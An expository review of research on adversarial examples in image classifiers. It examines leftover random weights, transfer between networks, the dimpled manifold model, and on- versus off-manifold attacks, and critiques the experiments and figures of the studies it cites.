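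CIFAR-10 images lie near a lower-dimensional linear subspace but not exactly in it, so weights along the remaining directions learn slowly rather than staying frozen. Each weight moves at a rate proportional to the data's variance along its direction. If a network learns a typical wide (high-variance) direction in about 100 steps, it takes about 50,000 to learn a typical narrow one. An ordinary training run of 200 epochs, with 128 images per step, has about 78,000 steps. Training therefore reaches the average narrow direction, and only weights along the very narrowest ones stay close to their starting values. The frozen-weight argument fits fully connected networks on MNIST better, because some pixels of the digits never vary.

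Most work on deeper networks so far concerns random weights. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) proves that, with probability at least 0.95, one gradient step of bounded L2 length changes the sign of a random convolutional network's output. For most inputs, that length is tiny compared with the input's own. The proof needs a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU, though the paper conjectures that similar ideas would work for it. A trained network shares this weakness only to the extent that training leaves the random weights unchanged, and it is uncertain how far that holds on natural images. There doesn't yet seem to be a theorem about trained networks on curved manifolds.

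### Transfer between networks

Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an input made to fool one network also fools another that learned the same task. Leftover random weights would not produce this effect, because two networks with different initial weights have unrelated leftover parts. A perturbation along the first network's universal direction would change the second network's score hardly more than random noise of the same length.

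In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) trained two fully connected MNIST networks of different depths. For each digit, they looked for as many mutually perpendicular perturbations as possible that fooled the first network within an L2 length of 5. They found 44 on average, of which about 25 also fooled the second network. Random combinations of these directions, also of length 5, fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. For a pair of convolutional networks, they found 15 directions, of which only 2 transferred.

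These counts are less impressive than they look, because the method picks perpendicular directions that all lean towards the gradient at the same angle. If a full-length step along the gradient raises the loss r times as much as is needed, the method can find about r² such directions. A count of 44 thus corresponds to a step nearly seven times as long as necessary. A length of 5 is also a large change for MNIST, where Tanay and Griffin needed 4.6 to fool a linear classifier on 99% of the digits.

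The measurements of boundary distance are harder to reconcile with the idea that leftover weights set the position of the boundary. If they did, a second network's boundary should be much further away in a direction chosen for the first. From an average digit, the first network's boundary lay 1.64 away in the adversarial direction, and the boundary of another undefended network was only 0.32 from it along the same line. For an adversarially trained network, the difference was 0.63. Tramèr and colleagues found similar agreement between most pairs of a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network.

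Part of the agreement between networks comes from the data. Tramèr and colleagues prove that, under natural assumptions, shifting inputs along the difference between the class means fools any accurate linear classifier, and they show that this can also hold for more complex models. In Haldar and colleagues' cluster model, the attacker builds the perturbation from the clusters' shifts, without using the network's weights. The same perturbation would therefore fool every network that converges when trained on the same data, even though it points off the manifold.

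Transfer is not universal either. Tramèr and colleagues built a variant of MNIST on which adversarial examples do not transfer between linear and quadratic models, although neither model is robust. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that perturbations from standardly trained models are more model-specific than those from adversarially trained models. Yet the standard models' perturbations transfer strongly between closely related networks, such as DenseNet121 and the deeper DenseNet201. Networks of different depths can't have the same initial weights, so leftover initial weights can't explain transfer between them.

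*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared which parts of an image make different classifiers vulnerable. The similarity was close to zero between standard classifiers and consistently positive between adversarially trained ones, and transfer followed the same pattern. Unrelated leftover weights would produce a near-zero similarity, but differences in architecture could too.

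The cleanest test would vary only the random starting weights. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) comes close by testing perturbations on an ensemble of models that differ only in random seed. It treats perturbations that transfer between models as exploiting predictive features of the data, and the rest as exploiting other weaknesses of the particular model. Leftover weights could explain only the second group. The paper also cites evidence that, for many architectures, different seeds lead to very similar decision boundaries, which would mean leftover weights have little effect.

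Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, found that the curvature of the boundary near test images was consistent across random seeds. This is weaker evidence than similar boundaries would be. Two networks with unrelated leftover weights could also have similar curvature, because large sets of random weights have nearly the same statistics even when they point in different directions.

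## Do the boundaries of deep networks run alongside the image manifold?

Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary is flat, so it can cross a line of data only once. Images of one class may be scattered over the manifold in many clusters, with other classes in between, and a deep network's boundary can bend to separate them. In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) proposed that such a boundary runs close alongside the whole image manifold, with shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side.

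### A sheet with dimples

Suppose the data lie on a flat, horizontal square halfway up a cube, with two classes arranged like the colours of a chessboard. In the dimpled manifold model, the boundary is a nearly horizontal sheet that dips slightly below one class and rises slightly above the other. In Shamir and colleagues' example, everything above the sheet counts as a cat and everything below it as guacamole, so a cat image needs to move down only a little to be classified as guacamole. If the boundary were instead made of vertical walls along the edges of the small squares, as we might expect, the image would have to move sideways as far as the nearest wall.

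Shamir and colleagues argue that training produces this shape in two phases. The boundary starts out randomly oriented because the initial weights are random, and it passes well above the data in some regions and well below in others. In each of these regions, the network gives every image the same label, so it misclassifies one class. Each training step pushes the boundary towards the misclassified images and leaves it alone near the others, so most pushes bring it closer to the data. This "clinging" phase is usually fast. In the slower "dimpling" phase that follows, small pushes move the boundary to the correct side of each training image.

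### How a dimple resembles a tilt

A simple formula gives a boundary of this shape. Suppose the data lie along a straight line, with cats at positions 0, 2 and 4 and guacamole at 1, 3 and 5. Let x be the position along the line, z the height above it, and

score = 3 cos(πx) + g z,

where a positive score means "cat" and g is the normal gradient. On the line itself z is zero, so every cat scores 3 and every guacamole −3, whatever the value of g. The boundary lies 3/g below each cat and 3/g above each guacamole, and it crosses the line halfway between neighbours.

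| Normal gradient g | Depth of the dimples | Distance along the data to the boundary | Angle at which the boundary crosses the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none (vertical walls) | 0.5 | 90° |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 72° |
| 30 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 17° |
| 300 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1.8° |

Near each crossing, the boundary looks like a tilted flat boundary, with a tilt of about 88° in the last row. Shamir and colleagues make the same observation about their own two-dimensional experiment, where zooming in between two data points shows the tilt Tanay and Griffin described.

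They think networks develop a large normal gradient because it makes training easier, since a boundary with shallow dimples can bend gently around the training images. They also use this to explain why robust networks tend to be less accurate, as limiting the gradient makes training harder. The formula doesn't support this argument if the data are flat. The scores on the data are then the same for every g and must still swing from 3 to −3 between neighbouring images, so a larger g flattens the boundary without making the function on the data any simpler. If the manifold curves, however, a direction that is normal at one point runs partly along the data elsewhere, and a gradient in that direction can help separate the classes.

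### What each picture predicts

In both pictures, an attacker who leaves the manifold reaches the boundary much sooner than one who moves along it. They differ in how the distance to the boundary varies from image to image. With a flat tilted boundary, an image three times as far from the crossing is three times as far from the boundary. A dimpled boundary lies at a similar depth below every cluster of cat images, so the distances should be similar. In the first version of the paper, Shamir and colleagues say that adversarial perturbations for many cat images have very similar L2 lengths, but they give no figures for the spread. The revised version omits this argument.

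Both pictures also predict perturbations that don't resemble the target class, because the shortest route to the boundary is off the manifold. Shamir and colleagues add that a random direction perpendicular to the guacamole images has tiny positive and negative entries in every pixel, and so looks like noise. Their comparison of norms weakens this explanation, because it shows that much of the noisy look comes from the choice of norm. Under an L2 limit, perturbations concentrate around the outline of the object, like a halo. Under an L-infinity limit, every pixel changes by the same amount, which produces the familiar uniform speckle.

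On this account, adversarial training deepens the dimples. An attack moves a cat image down by ε to reach the boundary and by another ε to get well past it. To learn to label the altered image "cat", a network must push its boundary below that image too, which makes the dimple about 2ε deeper. Altered cats move down and altered guacamole images move up, so the two classes don't run into each other as they would if each moved along the manifold towards the other.

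The model also explains why perturbations that fool robust networks partly resemble the target class. Deeper dimples have steeper sides, so more of the input gradient lies along the data. In the formula with g = 30, the component along the data is 22% of the gradient's length for an image at x = 0.25. If adversarial training makes the dimples four times as deep, so that g falls to 7.5, this share rises to 66%. But rotating a flat tilted boundary back towards the vertical also raises this share, because it lowers the normal gradient. Shamir and colleagues show deeper dimples in a network they trained adversarially on data in three dimensions, but they did not measure adversarially trained image classifiers.

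### Distances to the boundary for real images

To test the model on images, Shamir and colleagues needed the tangent directions at each image, so they trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short code and then reconstruct it. If the code has 128 numbers, the possible reconstructions form a surface with at most 128 dimensions. Changing each number slightly in turn and recording how the reconstruction changes gives 128 directions that span the tangent space.

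Their classifiers were a fully connected network for MNIST (98% accuracy), a seven-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (93%) and ResNet50, a standard 50-layer network, for ImageNet. They ran three versions of projected gradient descent in L2: unrestricted, confined to the tangent directions, and confined to the directions perpendicular to them. Each attack stopped as soon as the predicted class changed. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder was trained only on planes and cars, and the ImageNet one only on goldfish and white sharks, so the tests on those two datasets used only images from those classes.

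| Dataset | Coordinates | Tangent directions | Unrestricted attack (L2) | Off the manifold | Along the manifold | Along, relative to unrestricted | Same factor for a boundary facing a random way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 16 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 3.68 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 128 | 0.30 | 0.305 | 1.87 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 3,584 | 0.149 | 0.152 | 0.849 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

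An attacker restricted to off-manifold directions barely has to go any farther, but one restricted to directions along the manifold has to go four to six times as far. As the last column shows, this is roughly what we would expect if the boundary's orientation were unrelated to the manifold. A random direction in 3,072 dimensions has only about a fifth of its length within any given 128 directions, so an attacker confined to those would have to go about 4.9 times as far. Only the CIFAR-10 network exceeds this figure, and its measurement is coarse because, according to the reported settings, the attack along the manifold moved in steps of 1.2. The average distance of 1.87 is therefore probably an overestimate. The networks' boundaries are close in off-manifold directions, but these figures give little evidence that training oriented them that way.

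The same data allow a rough test for dimples. If the boundary near an image is flat, all the results follow from one ratio, the length of the unrestricted perturbation divided by the length of its tangent part. Shamir and colleagues measured this ratio in a separate experiment and found 3.68 for MNIST, 5.59 for CIFAR-10 and 5.5 for ImageNet. A flat boundary should then be that many times as far away along the manifold as it is without the restriction, which gives distances of 3.72, 1.68 and 0.82. The measured distances are 3.68, 1.87 and 0.849. The tangent part alone should cause 7%, 3% and 3% of the total change in the scores, and the measured shares are 8%, 4% and 2%.

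A dimpled boundary would curve towards the data on either side of the image, so an attacker moving along the manifold would reach it sooner than the flat estimate predicts. For the image at x = 0.25 in the formula, the flat estimate is 0.32 and the true distance is 0.25. In the three datasets, the measured distance is either about equal to the flat estimate or a little longer. These are averages over many images, and attacks tend to overshoot the boundary, so dimples remain possible. But a boundary that is flat over the length of the attack would explain the measurements equally well.

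How well the autoencoder captures the manifold is also uncertain. Shamir and colleagues report an average L2 distance of 7.88 between CIFAR-10 images and their reconstructions, 26 times the distance to the boundary. (The mean squared error they also report would imply a distance of about 0.55 on the same pixel scale, still more than the 0.30 to the boundary.) So the tangent directions belong to a point much further from the image than the boundary is. The autoencoders also use many more directions than the data have according to the neighbour-based estimates by Pope and colleagues (128 against 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10, and 3,584 against 26 to 43 for ImageNet). If those estimates are right, most of the "tangent" directions lead off the manifold, and the true distance along it is longer than the table shows.

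In the ImageNet example, a perturbation of size 0.849 over 150,528 coordinates changes each one by about half a step out of 255. That change is too small to see, yet the attack supposedly moved the shark along the manifold of natural images towards another class. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the tangent perturbations did look meaningful. In an attack that turned an 8 into a 2, the tangent part blackened segments of the two loops, and in one that turned a plane into a ship, it made the grass blue like the sea.

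*The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) reports a similar pattern in feature attributions, which indicate how much each pixel contributed to a network's answer. It uses autoencoders for five datasets, including MNIST, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays, to present visual evidence that the tangent parts of attributions match what people see in the image. However, the decoder can produce only changes that resemble variations in its training images, so even random noise would look smoother and more image-like after projection onto its tangent directions. Some of the apparent meaning therefore comes from the autoencoder.

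### Synthetic demonstrations and objections to them

Yannic Kilcher, who reviews machine learning papers on video, published a response in June 2021, days after the paper appeared. He disagrees with the model and proposes an alternative, the "stretchy feature model" (Let's Play Index, *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*). He also released replication code in a notebook, *dimple_test.ipynb* (yk, 2021). The revised version of the paper doesn't cite him. The design of the synthetic experiments is open to several objections that don't depend on his alternative.

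Shamir and colleagues could observe the two phases directly only in two and three dimensions. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 4,000 units, first on points along a line in a square and then on points on a plane in a cube. In both cases the boundary came very close to the data within a few epochs and then bent gently to fit the labels. The input gradients at the training points were nearly perpendicular to the line or plane.

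Some of this steepness comes from the architecture. The output weights were fixed at random to 1 or −1, so the score adds up 4,000 units without scaling them down. With PyTorch's default starting weights for three inputs, the initial slope of the score in any one direction is typically about 15. The initialisation that Melamed and colleagues analysed would divide the output by √4,000, giving a slope of about 0.24. For a score of 3, the boundary would be 0.2 away at the steeper slope and nearly 13 away at the gentler one, far outside a cube with sides of length 1. Training changes these slopes, but a network that starts so steep is much more likely to end up with shallow dimples.

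The plane's height in the cube also matters. Every training point has a third coordinate of 0.5, so training changes the weights on that coordinate just as it changes a constant term. If the plane lay at height zero, these weights would keep their starting values, as in Melamed and colleagues' proof for two-layer networks, and training could not use them to push the boundary against the plane. Photographs generally have no coordinate that is constant, whether at zero or at another value, so a boundary that clings to the plane in the cube is weak evidence about image classifiers.

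The first version of the paper included larger tests without constant coordinates. Shamir and colleagues drew random points with 128 coordinates between 0 and 1, labelled each point by whether its coordinates averaged below 0.5, and mapped the points into 3,072 dimensions. One map was linear, another passed each output through a sine wave with its own frequency, and a third used polynomials of degree up to 20 instead of sine waves. They trained a fully connected network on each dataset and took a single attack step from each of 100 new points.

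| Map into 3,072 dimensions | Accuracy | Length of the attack step relative to its tangent part |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97% | 1.0001 |
| Sine waves | 94% | 32.77 |
| Polynomials | 93% | 18.11 |
| (Random direction, for comparison) | | 4.9 |

In the linear case, the attack stayed almost exactly on the manifold, although 2,944 directions led off it. The off-manifold part of the step was about 1.4% as long as the tangent part, so any weights left over from initialization were tiny compared with those that training added. Shamir and colleagues had expected this, since off-manifold directions don't help a network when a flat boundary already separates flat data. High codimension alone therefore doesn't make the boundary run alongside the data.

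For the curved maps, the steps were much closer to perpendicular than a random direction would be. This is the paper's strongest evidence for an active preference for off-manifold directions, but a tightly curled manifold can produce a large ratio even when the boundary doesn't run alongside it. Suppose the data lie on a curve with coordinates t and ½ sin(100t), and the class depends only on the sign of t. The best boundary is the vertical line t = 0, and the shortest perturbation changes only t. But the curve is so steep at most points that moving along it mostly changes the second coordinate, which the classifier rightly ignores. The shortest perturbation is therefore nearly perpendicular to the curve, with an average ratio of about 32.

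Shamir and colleagues checked that the attacks on the sine-wave data weren't just reaching examples of the other class. The perturbations had an average length of about 0.5, while the closest pair of points was more than 25 apart, so the boundary is close to the data. But two unrelated points on such sine waves would typically be about 28 apart, so even the nearest neighbours in this dataset are hardly closer than unrelated points. Photographs are probably less scattered.

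They also acknowledge that convolutional networks give different ratios on these data. Convolutions treat neighbouring coordinates as related, so the ratio depends on the order of the coordinates and could exceed 100 with the sine waves in a suitable order. The objection that the synthetic results depend on the architecture is therefore correct, but it matters less for the image experiments, where a fully connected network and two convolutional ones gave broadly similar factors. The revised paper omits the tests in 3,072 dimensions.

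### Does the boundary move closer during training?

To look for clinging in a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, Shamir and colleagues measured the average distance from test images to the boundary after each epoch. The distance fell rapidly in the first few epochs, then fluctuated without falling further. They had found the same pattern for 100 randomly chosen images in an earlier experiment with two artificial classes, one made of the even-numbered CIFAR-10 labels and the other of the odd-numbered labels.

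A boundary can be close to the images without clinging to them. If pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, a flat boundary through the average image at a random angle typically lies about 0.25 from a CIFAR-10 image. A trained network's boundary lies at 0.30, but unlike the random one, it classifies 93% of the images correctly at that distance. Shamir and colleagues themselves note that a random boundary starts out much closer to the data in high dimensions than in the cube.

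The only evidence for a clinging phase is the early drop in distance, and a boundary that tilted during training would produce the same drop. The measurement also covers only the images themselves, but the claim that the boundary follows the manifold includes the stretches between images, where the network has no examples. Testing this would require measuring distances from points along a path on the manifold between two images, which is hard when the autoencoder only approximates the manifold.

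### Learning from wrong labels

In 2019, a group at MIT reported that a network can learn to classify normal images from a training set in which every label looks wrong. They trained a network on ordinary images and used it to turn each training image into an adversarial example of another class. They then trained a new network only on these altered images, labelled with the class that the attack aimed for, so an image that looks like a cat might be labelled "guacamole". Yet the new network labels many ordinary cat images correctly. The group attributed this to predictive features in images that people don't notice.

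Shamir and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. Suppose the image manifold is at height 0 and the first network's boundary passes ε below the cats and ε above the guacamole images, with "cat" on the upper side. The attack moves cats down to −2ε and guacamole images up to 2ε. The second network is trained with the altered cats labelled "guacamole", so its boundary must pass above them. If it stays as close to its training images as the first network's boundary did, it passes at −ε. By the same reasoning, it passes at ε near the altered guacamole images. The two boundaries therefore coincide, and the second network classifies ordinary cats, at height 0, as cats.

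This works only if the second network's dimples are less than 2ε deep. If they were 3ε deep, its boundary would pass above the ordinary cats and the network would misclassify them. A simpler boundary, a flat sheet at height 0, would also classify the whole altered training set correctly, and it would be 2ε from the altered images instead of ε. But it would cut through the ordinary images and so be useless on them. The explanation therefore needs training to prefer a dimpled boundary close to the altered images over a flat one further away.

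The drawing also has only one vertical direction, while an image has thousands of normal directions. The two boundaries can coincide only if both networks use the same ones. If both boundaries stay close to the same manifold, that explains why both are close to an image, but not why the same perturbation crosses both. Tramèr and colleagues found that it often does. Shamir and colleagues call transfer between networks the main open problem for their model and hope that the shared shape of the manifold will help explain it.

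### Other evidence on the shape of the boundary

The dimpled manifold model implies that huge regions on either side of the manifold contain "pseudo-images", which the network labels as cats or guacamole although they look like neither. Salvatore and colleagues measured very high-dimensional class regions, which is consistent with this but only weak evidence about how the boundary runs beside the manifold. A network whose boundaries are perpendicular to the manifold would also have class regions that extend in every direction, and their search started far from the manifold.

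Many-step attacks work better than single-step ones, which implies that the boundary bends somewhat over the length of a typical attack, even if the bending is too slight to appear in the averages for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Bending alone is not evidence for dimples, because the boundary could curve away from the image as easily as towards it.

The direction in which the boundary curves would help to decide between the dimpled model and a flat tilted boundary. If an image of a cat sits at the centre of a dimple, the boundary beneath it curves towards the image in every tangent direction, whereas a flat tilted boundary doesn't curve at all. Paiton and colleagues found that curvature near test images is consistent across random seeds, which suggests that the data and the architecture shape the boundary more than the starting weights do. This finding would support the dimpled model only if the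 boundary also curved towards the images along the manifold.

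## Do the adversarial perturbations of real networks leave the manifold?

Nearly every adversarial perturbation of an image leaves the data manifold, but so does random noise, which rarely fools a network. The fact that adversarial perturbations are "mostly off-manifold" is therefore informative only if we know how far off the manifold a random perturbation would be.

### The chance baseline

Take the 98 principal components that hold 90% of CIFAR-10's variance, and treat the subspace they span as the data manifold. On average, a random direction spreads its squared length evenly over all 3,072 dimensions, so 98/3,072 of it, or 3.2%, falls within the subspace and 96.8% falls outside. In terms of length, the off-manifold part is 98% as long as the whole perturbation, and the part along the data is 18% as long. (These add up to more than 100% because they are two sides of a right triangle.)

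| Dataset | Coordinates | Directions counted as along the data | Off-manifold share of a random direction's squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 86 (90% of the variance) | 89.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 98 (90% of the variance) | 96.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 26 (top neighbour-based estimate) | 99.2% |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 43 (top neighbour-based estimate) | 99.97% |

An ideal classifier, one that responded only to changes along the data, would fall far below this baseline. Its normal gradient would be zero, so the shortest perturbations that fool it would have no off-manifold part. A network about equally sensitive in every direction would match the baseline. Leftover random weights and high codimension would produce roughly this result. A network that had tilted strongly towards low-variance directions would exceed the baseline. On CIFAR-10, for example, an off-manifold share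 of 99.9% would leave only 0.1% along the 98 main directions, about a thirtieth of the share a random perturbation would have there.

A measured off-manifold share of 90% would be evidence that attacks favour directions along the data, because the remaining 10% would be three times the on-manifold share of a random perturbation. Shamir and colleagues used autoencoders to measure these shares for image classifiers and found them close to the random baseline.

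### Angles on the circles

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell measured the direction of adversarial perturbations for networks trained on CIRCLES, their dataset of two concentric circles whose points have extra coordinates that are always zero. From each point, they took one step of L2 length 1 along the gradient and computed the angle between this step and the normal space, the set of all directions perpendicular to the circle at that point.

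They report the share of perturbations that lie within 10° of the normal space. A random direction is within 10° if its component along the circle is less than 0.174 (the sine of 10°) of its length. The last column is calculated from this condition.

| Codimension | Perturbations within 10° of the normal space | Random directions within 10° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
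| 500 | 93% | 99.99% |

At codimensions 1 and 10, the perturbations are much closer to perpendicular to the manifold than random directions would be. At 100 the difference is small, and at 500 it reverses, with 7% of the networks' perturbations lying more than 10° from the normal space, compared with about one random direction in 10,000. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell present these angles as support for the role of high codimension, but the measured share of perturbations near the normal space hardly changes with codimension, and at 500 the angles are no evidence that perturbations favor normal directions more than random ones do.

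The figures for low codimension are well above chance but lower than a perfect classifier would score. The normal space of a circle includes the radial direction, which points straight towards or away from the other circle, and at codimension 1 it includes no other direction. If a classifier's boundary ran exactly halfway between the circles and ignored the extra coordinates, all its gradients would be radial, and 100% of its perturbations would lie within 10° of the normal space.

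A perturbation can therefore be perpendicular to the circle and still lie in the plane of the circles, so these angles don't distinguish an attack through the empty coordinates from a legitimate move towards the other class. A better measure would be the share of each perturbation's squared length that falls in the empty coordinates. That share would be zero for a perfect classifier. For a random direction, it would be 82% at codimension 10 and 99.6% at codimension 500.

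### Attacks confined to a known manifold

Another approach is to confine the attacker to the manifold and see whether the attack still works. A generative model makes this possible because it turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into an image that resembles its training images. The attacker changes the code instead of the pixels. If the model is good, a successful attack produces an on-manifold adversarial example, an image that belongs to the natural data but is misclassified.

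Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) ran this test in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*. According to Kindermans and Staats (2022) in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Stutz et al. first searched for adversarial examples on a manifold learned by VAE-GANs, a type of generative model. They then repeated the test on synthetic data from a known generating process, because errors in the learned manifold could have affected the result. Most ordinary adversarial examples left the manifold, and networks with greater on-manifold robustness seemed to generalise better.

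The first finding is what we would expect of almost any perturbation. The second is more informative about on-manifold errors. If the altered image is valid, the classifier's mistake is an ordinary test error close to a correctly classified image, so a network with fewer test errors should also have fewer on-manifold adversarial examples.

Kindermans and Staats built a dataset, Squiggles, that allows a more precise test of this. Each 60-by-60-pixel image shows a curve, and the task is to tell whether the curve crosses itself. A latent code of 1,200 numbers determines 100 points on the curve, and the points determine both the picture and the label. After any change to the code, a program can check whether the new curve crosses itself, so an attack doesn't count as successful if the true label has changed too.

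They trained a ResNet-34 on 66 million of these images without repeating any, about 55 times the size of ImageNet's training set. It classified 98.75% of test images correctly, and its errors were mostly on hard images. They estimated an image's difficulty by measuring how little its code had to change before the true label changed. A change of 0.01875 or less was enough for 53% of the misclassified images, compared with 6% of images overall.

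They then attacked the network in two ways, both with projected gradient descent and an L2 limit:

| Attack | Limit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 98.75% |
| Changing the latent code | 0.075, the most effective of nine sizes from 0.01875 to 4.8 | 94.8% |
| Changing the pixels | 0.15 | 12.86% |

The two limits are in different units, so they can't be compared directly. But the on-manifold attack could use any of nine sizes, and the larger ones often changed the curve enough to flip its true label. Even so, it lowered the network's accuracy by only about 4 points, while a pixel change too small to notice lowered it by 86. The pixel attack worked on both easy and hard images. A small normal gradient combined with a large tangent gradient could not produce this pattern.

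The 94.8% is probably somewhat too high. Accuracy rose again at the larger sizes, which wouldn't happen with a perfect attacker, because a larger limit still allows smaller changes. The attack pushes the network away from the original label, and once the curve has changed class, the network's new answer is correct. An attacker that looked for mistakes in the narrow region around the true boundary, or that chose the best size for each image, would find more.

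Kindermans and Staats also say that nearly all the pixel-space adversarial examples lie outside the manifold. This is true, but it would also be true of random noise. Each picture depends only on the 100 points, and the drawing procedure fixes the curve's size and position, so the manifold has at most 197 dimensions out of 3,600. A random perturbation therefore has about 97% of its length off the manifold.

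To test whether the attacks work by leaving the manifold, they trained another network on images with added Gaussian noise (standard deviation 0.08 per pixel). They reasoned that noise inflates the manifold, so small adversarial perturbations no longer leave it. Accuracy under the same pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%, and the remaining errors were mostly on images that are objectively hard. They conclude that leaving the manifold explains 92% of the successful attacks.

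That conclusion goes a little too far. In 3,600 dimensions, noise of this size almost always has a length between 4.6 and 5.0, so the network didn't learn to classify images perturbed by 0.15 by seeing examples at that distance. More likely, the noise penalised large gradients in any direction, because they make the scores of noisy images unreliable. Almost all directions are off the manifold, so most of the benefit would come from a smaller normal gradient, but the experiment doesn't isolate those directions.

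They also split the attacks on the noise-trained network into parts along and off the manifold. These perturbations looked meaningful and concentrated on the relevant part of the curve, but most of their power came from the off-manifold part. So a perturbation can look meaningful to a person without being on the manifold.

### On-manifold attacks on photographs

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*. Using two approximations of the manifold, they report that on-manifold attacks on image classifiers succeed more often than off-manifold ones.

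The first was a conditional generative model, which produces images of a given class. The attacker fixes the class, which is meant to preserve the true label, and searches for a nearby code whose image the classifier gets wrong. The classifiers were a small convolutional network for MNIST, an 18-layer network for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer network for ImageNet. Each figure is the classifier's accuracy under a many-step attack.

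| Dataset | Training | Clean images | Pixel attack | Generative attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 98.82% | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| MNIST | Adversarial (pixels) | 98.73% | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 91.80% | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial (pixels) | 80.72% | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial (pixels) | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% |

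For ordinarily trained networks, the generative attack did better only on CIFAR-10, by two points. The pixel attack did better on MNIST and ImageNet, so this experiment gives little support to the general claim. The large differences are in the adversarially trained networks, which had been trained against the pixel attack but not the generative one. Networks trained on generative attacks were instead vulnerable to the pixel attack. On MNIST, such a network kept 96.78% accuracy against the generative attack but only 2.11% against the pixel attack.

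The network learned to handle changes that the generator can produce, but this did not make it more robust to small pixel changes. If ordinary adversarial perturbations mostly moved images along the manifold, this training should have helped at least somewhat.

Xiao and colleagues also cite Stutz, Hein and Schiele for the finding that on-manifold adversarial examples can improve accuracy on clean images. In their own experiments, training on generative attacks raised clean accuracy from 74.72% to 78.10% on ImageNet but lowered it from 91.80% to 78.93% on CIFAR-10. A generator that produced only valid, correctly labelled images should not lower accuracy this much, so the CIFAR-10 generator may have produced many poor ones.

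The second approximation avoids generators. It applies principal component analysis to each class's training images, then confines an L2 attack to the directions of greatest variance (the "on-manifold" attack) or least variance (the "off-manifold" attack). Both attacks use the same number of directions, which partly controls for chance. This test is also the closest of these to the idea of boundary tilting.

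An ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 92.14% clean accuracy kept 12% accuracy under attacks restricted to the 500 widest directions, 22% under attacks restricted to the 500 narrowest, and about 5% under an unrestricted attack. It was thus somewhat more sensitive to the widest directions, which counts against the idea that its boundary had tilted mainly towards the narrowest ones.

The 22% figure is just as important. Images hardly vary along the bottom 500 directions, yet small changes along them made the network misclassify most images it had classified correctly. Per direction, the network was almost as sensitive to these as to the directions that carry nearly all the variation between images. An ideal classifier would be far less sensitive to the bottom directions unless they carry information about the class. An attack along 500 randomly chosen directions would show whether the network is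 more sensitive than average to both groups or only to the widest directions, but the experiment didn't include one.

The corresponding figures for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network are inconsistent. Xiao and colleagues report 58.74% and 66.43% accuracy for attacks confined to 1,000 directions, but 73.22% for an unrestricted attack. An unrestricted attack can do anything a confined one can, so it should leave the lowest accuracy. Either the attacks differed in size or strength, or some of the numbers are wrong. The paper's text also assigns the lower figure to the bottom directions, which contradicts the conclusion drawn from it.

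Xiao and colleagues add a theoretical analysis of data drawn from several Gaussian clusters, where the true manifold is known. They prove that on-manifold attacks do substantial damage there, and that ordinary adversarial training concentrates on off-manifold directions and neglects on-manifold ones. They attribute this to off-manifold perturbations raising the loss more. These results are compatible with the codimension explanation, which allows for on-manifold adversarial examples.

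### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from what each test counts as the manifold. On Squiggles, an image is on the manifold if the drawing program can produce it, and the program also supplies its label. For photographs, the generator's output stands in for the manifold. The generator may leave artefacts that no camera would produce, and a classifier that fails because of them has failed on an off-manifold input. The attack also starts from the generator's reconstruction of the photograph, not the photograph itself. Xiao and colleagues' main comparison omits results for unattacked reconstructions, so some of the errors could come from the reconstruction alone.

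The subspace spanned by the top principal components is another approximation to the data manifold, but it is crude at the scale of adversarial perturbations. If pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, the total variance of CIFAR-10 images is 192. The top 216 components hold 95% of it and the other 2,856 hold the remaining 9.6, so a typical image lies about 3.10 from the 216-dimensional subspace. An attack of length 0.5 perpendicular to the subspace would usually increase that distance to about 3.14. By this measure, the attacked image is no farther off the manifold than many ordinary photographs.

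Conversely, most of the subspace consists of blurry patterns that are not pictures of anything. If the CIFAR-10 manifold has about 26 dimensions, at least 474 of the top 500 directions lead off it at any given image. An attack that Xiao and colleagues call on-manifold can therefore be off-manifold by the tangent-direction definition. The division between on-manifold and off-manifold would be different again with Shamir and colleagues' autoencoder, which has 128 tangent directions per image.

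The attacks also had different size limits. The generative attack on CIFAR-10 could change the latent code by up to 0.1, and the pixel attack could change each pixel by up to 8/255. Xiao and colleagues note that generative adversarial examples are not close to the clean images, because a small change in the code can cause a large change in the picture. The generative attack succeeds on most photographs, but a person might notice the changes.

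The treatment of labels may matter even more. If Kindermans and Staats had kept each curve's original label, the test would have counted an error whenever an attack turned a crossing curve into a non-crossing one and the network classified the new curve correctly. Larger attacks would have produced more of these false errors. A conditional generator reduces this problem for photographs, but nobody can compute the true label of its output, and a code near the edge of a class may produce an image that most people would assign to another class.

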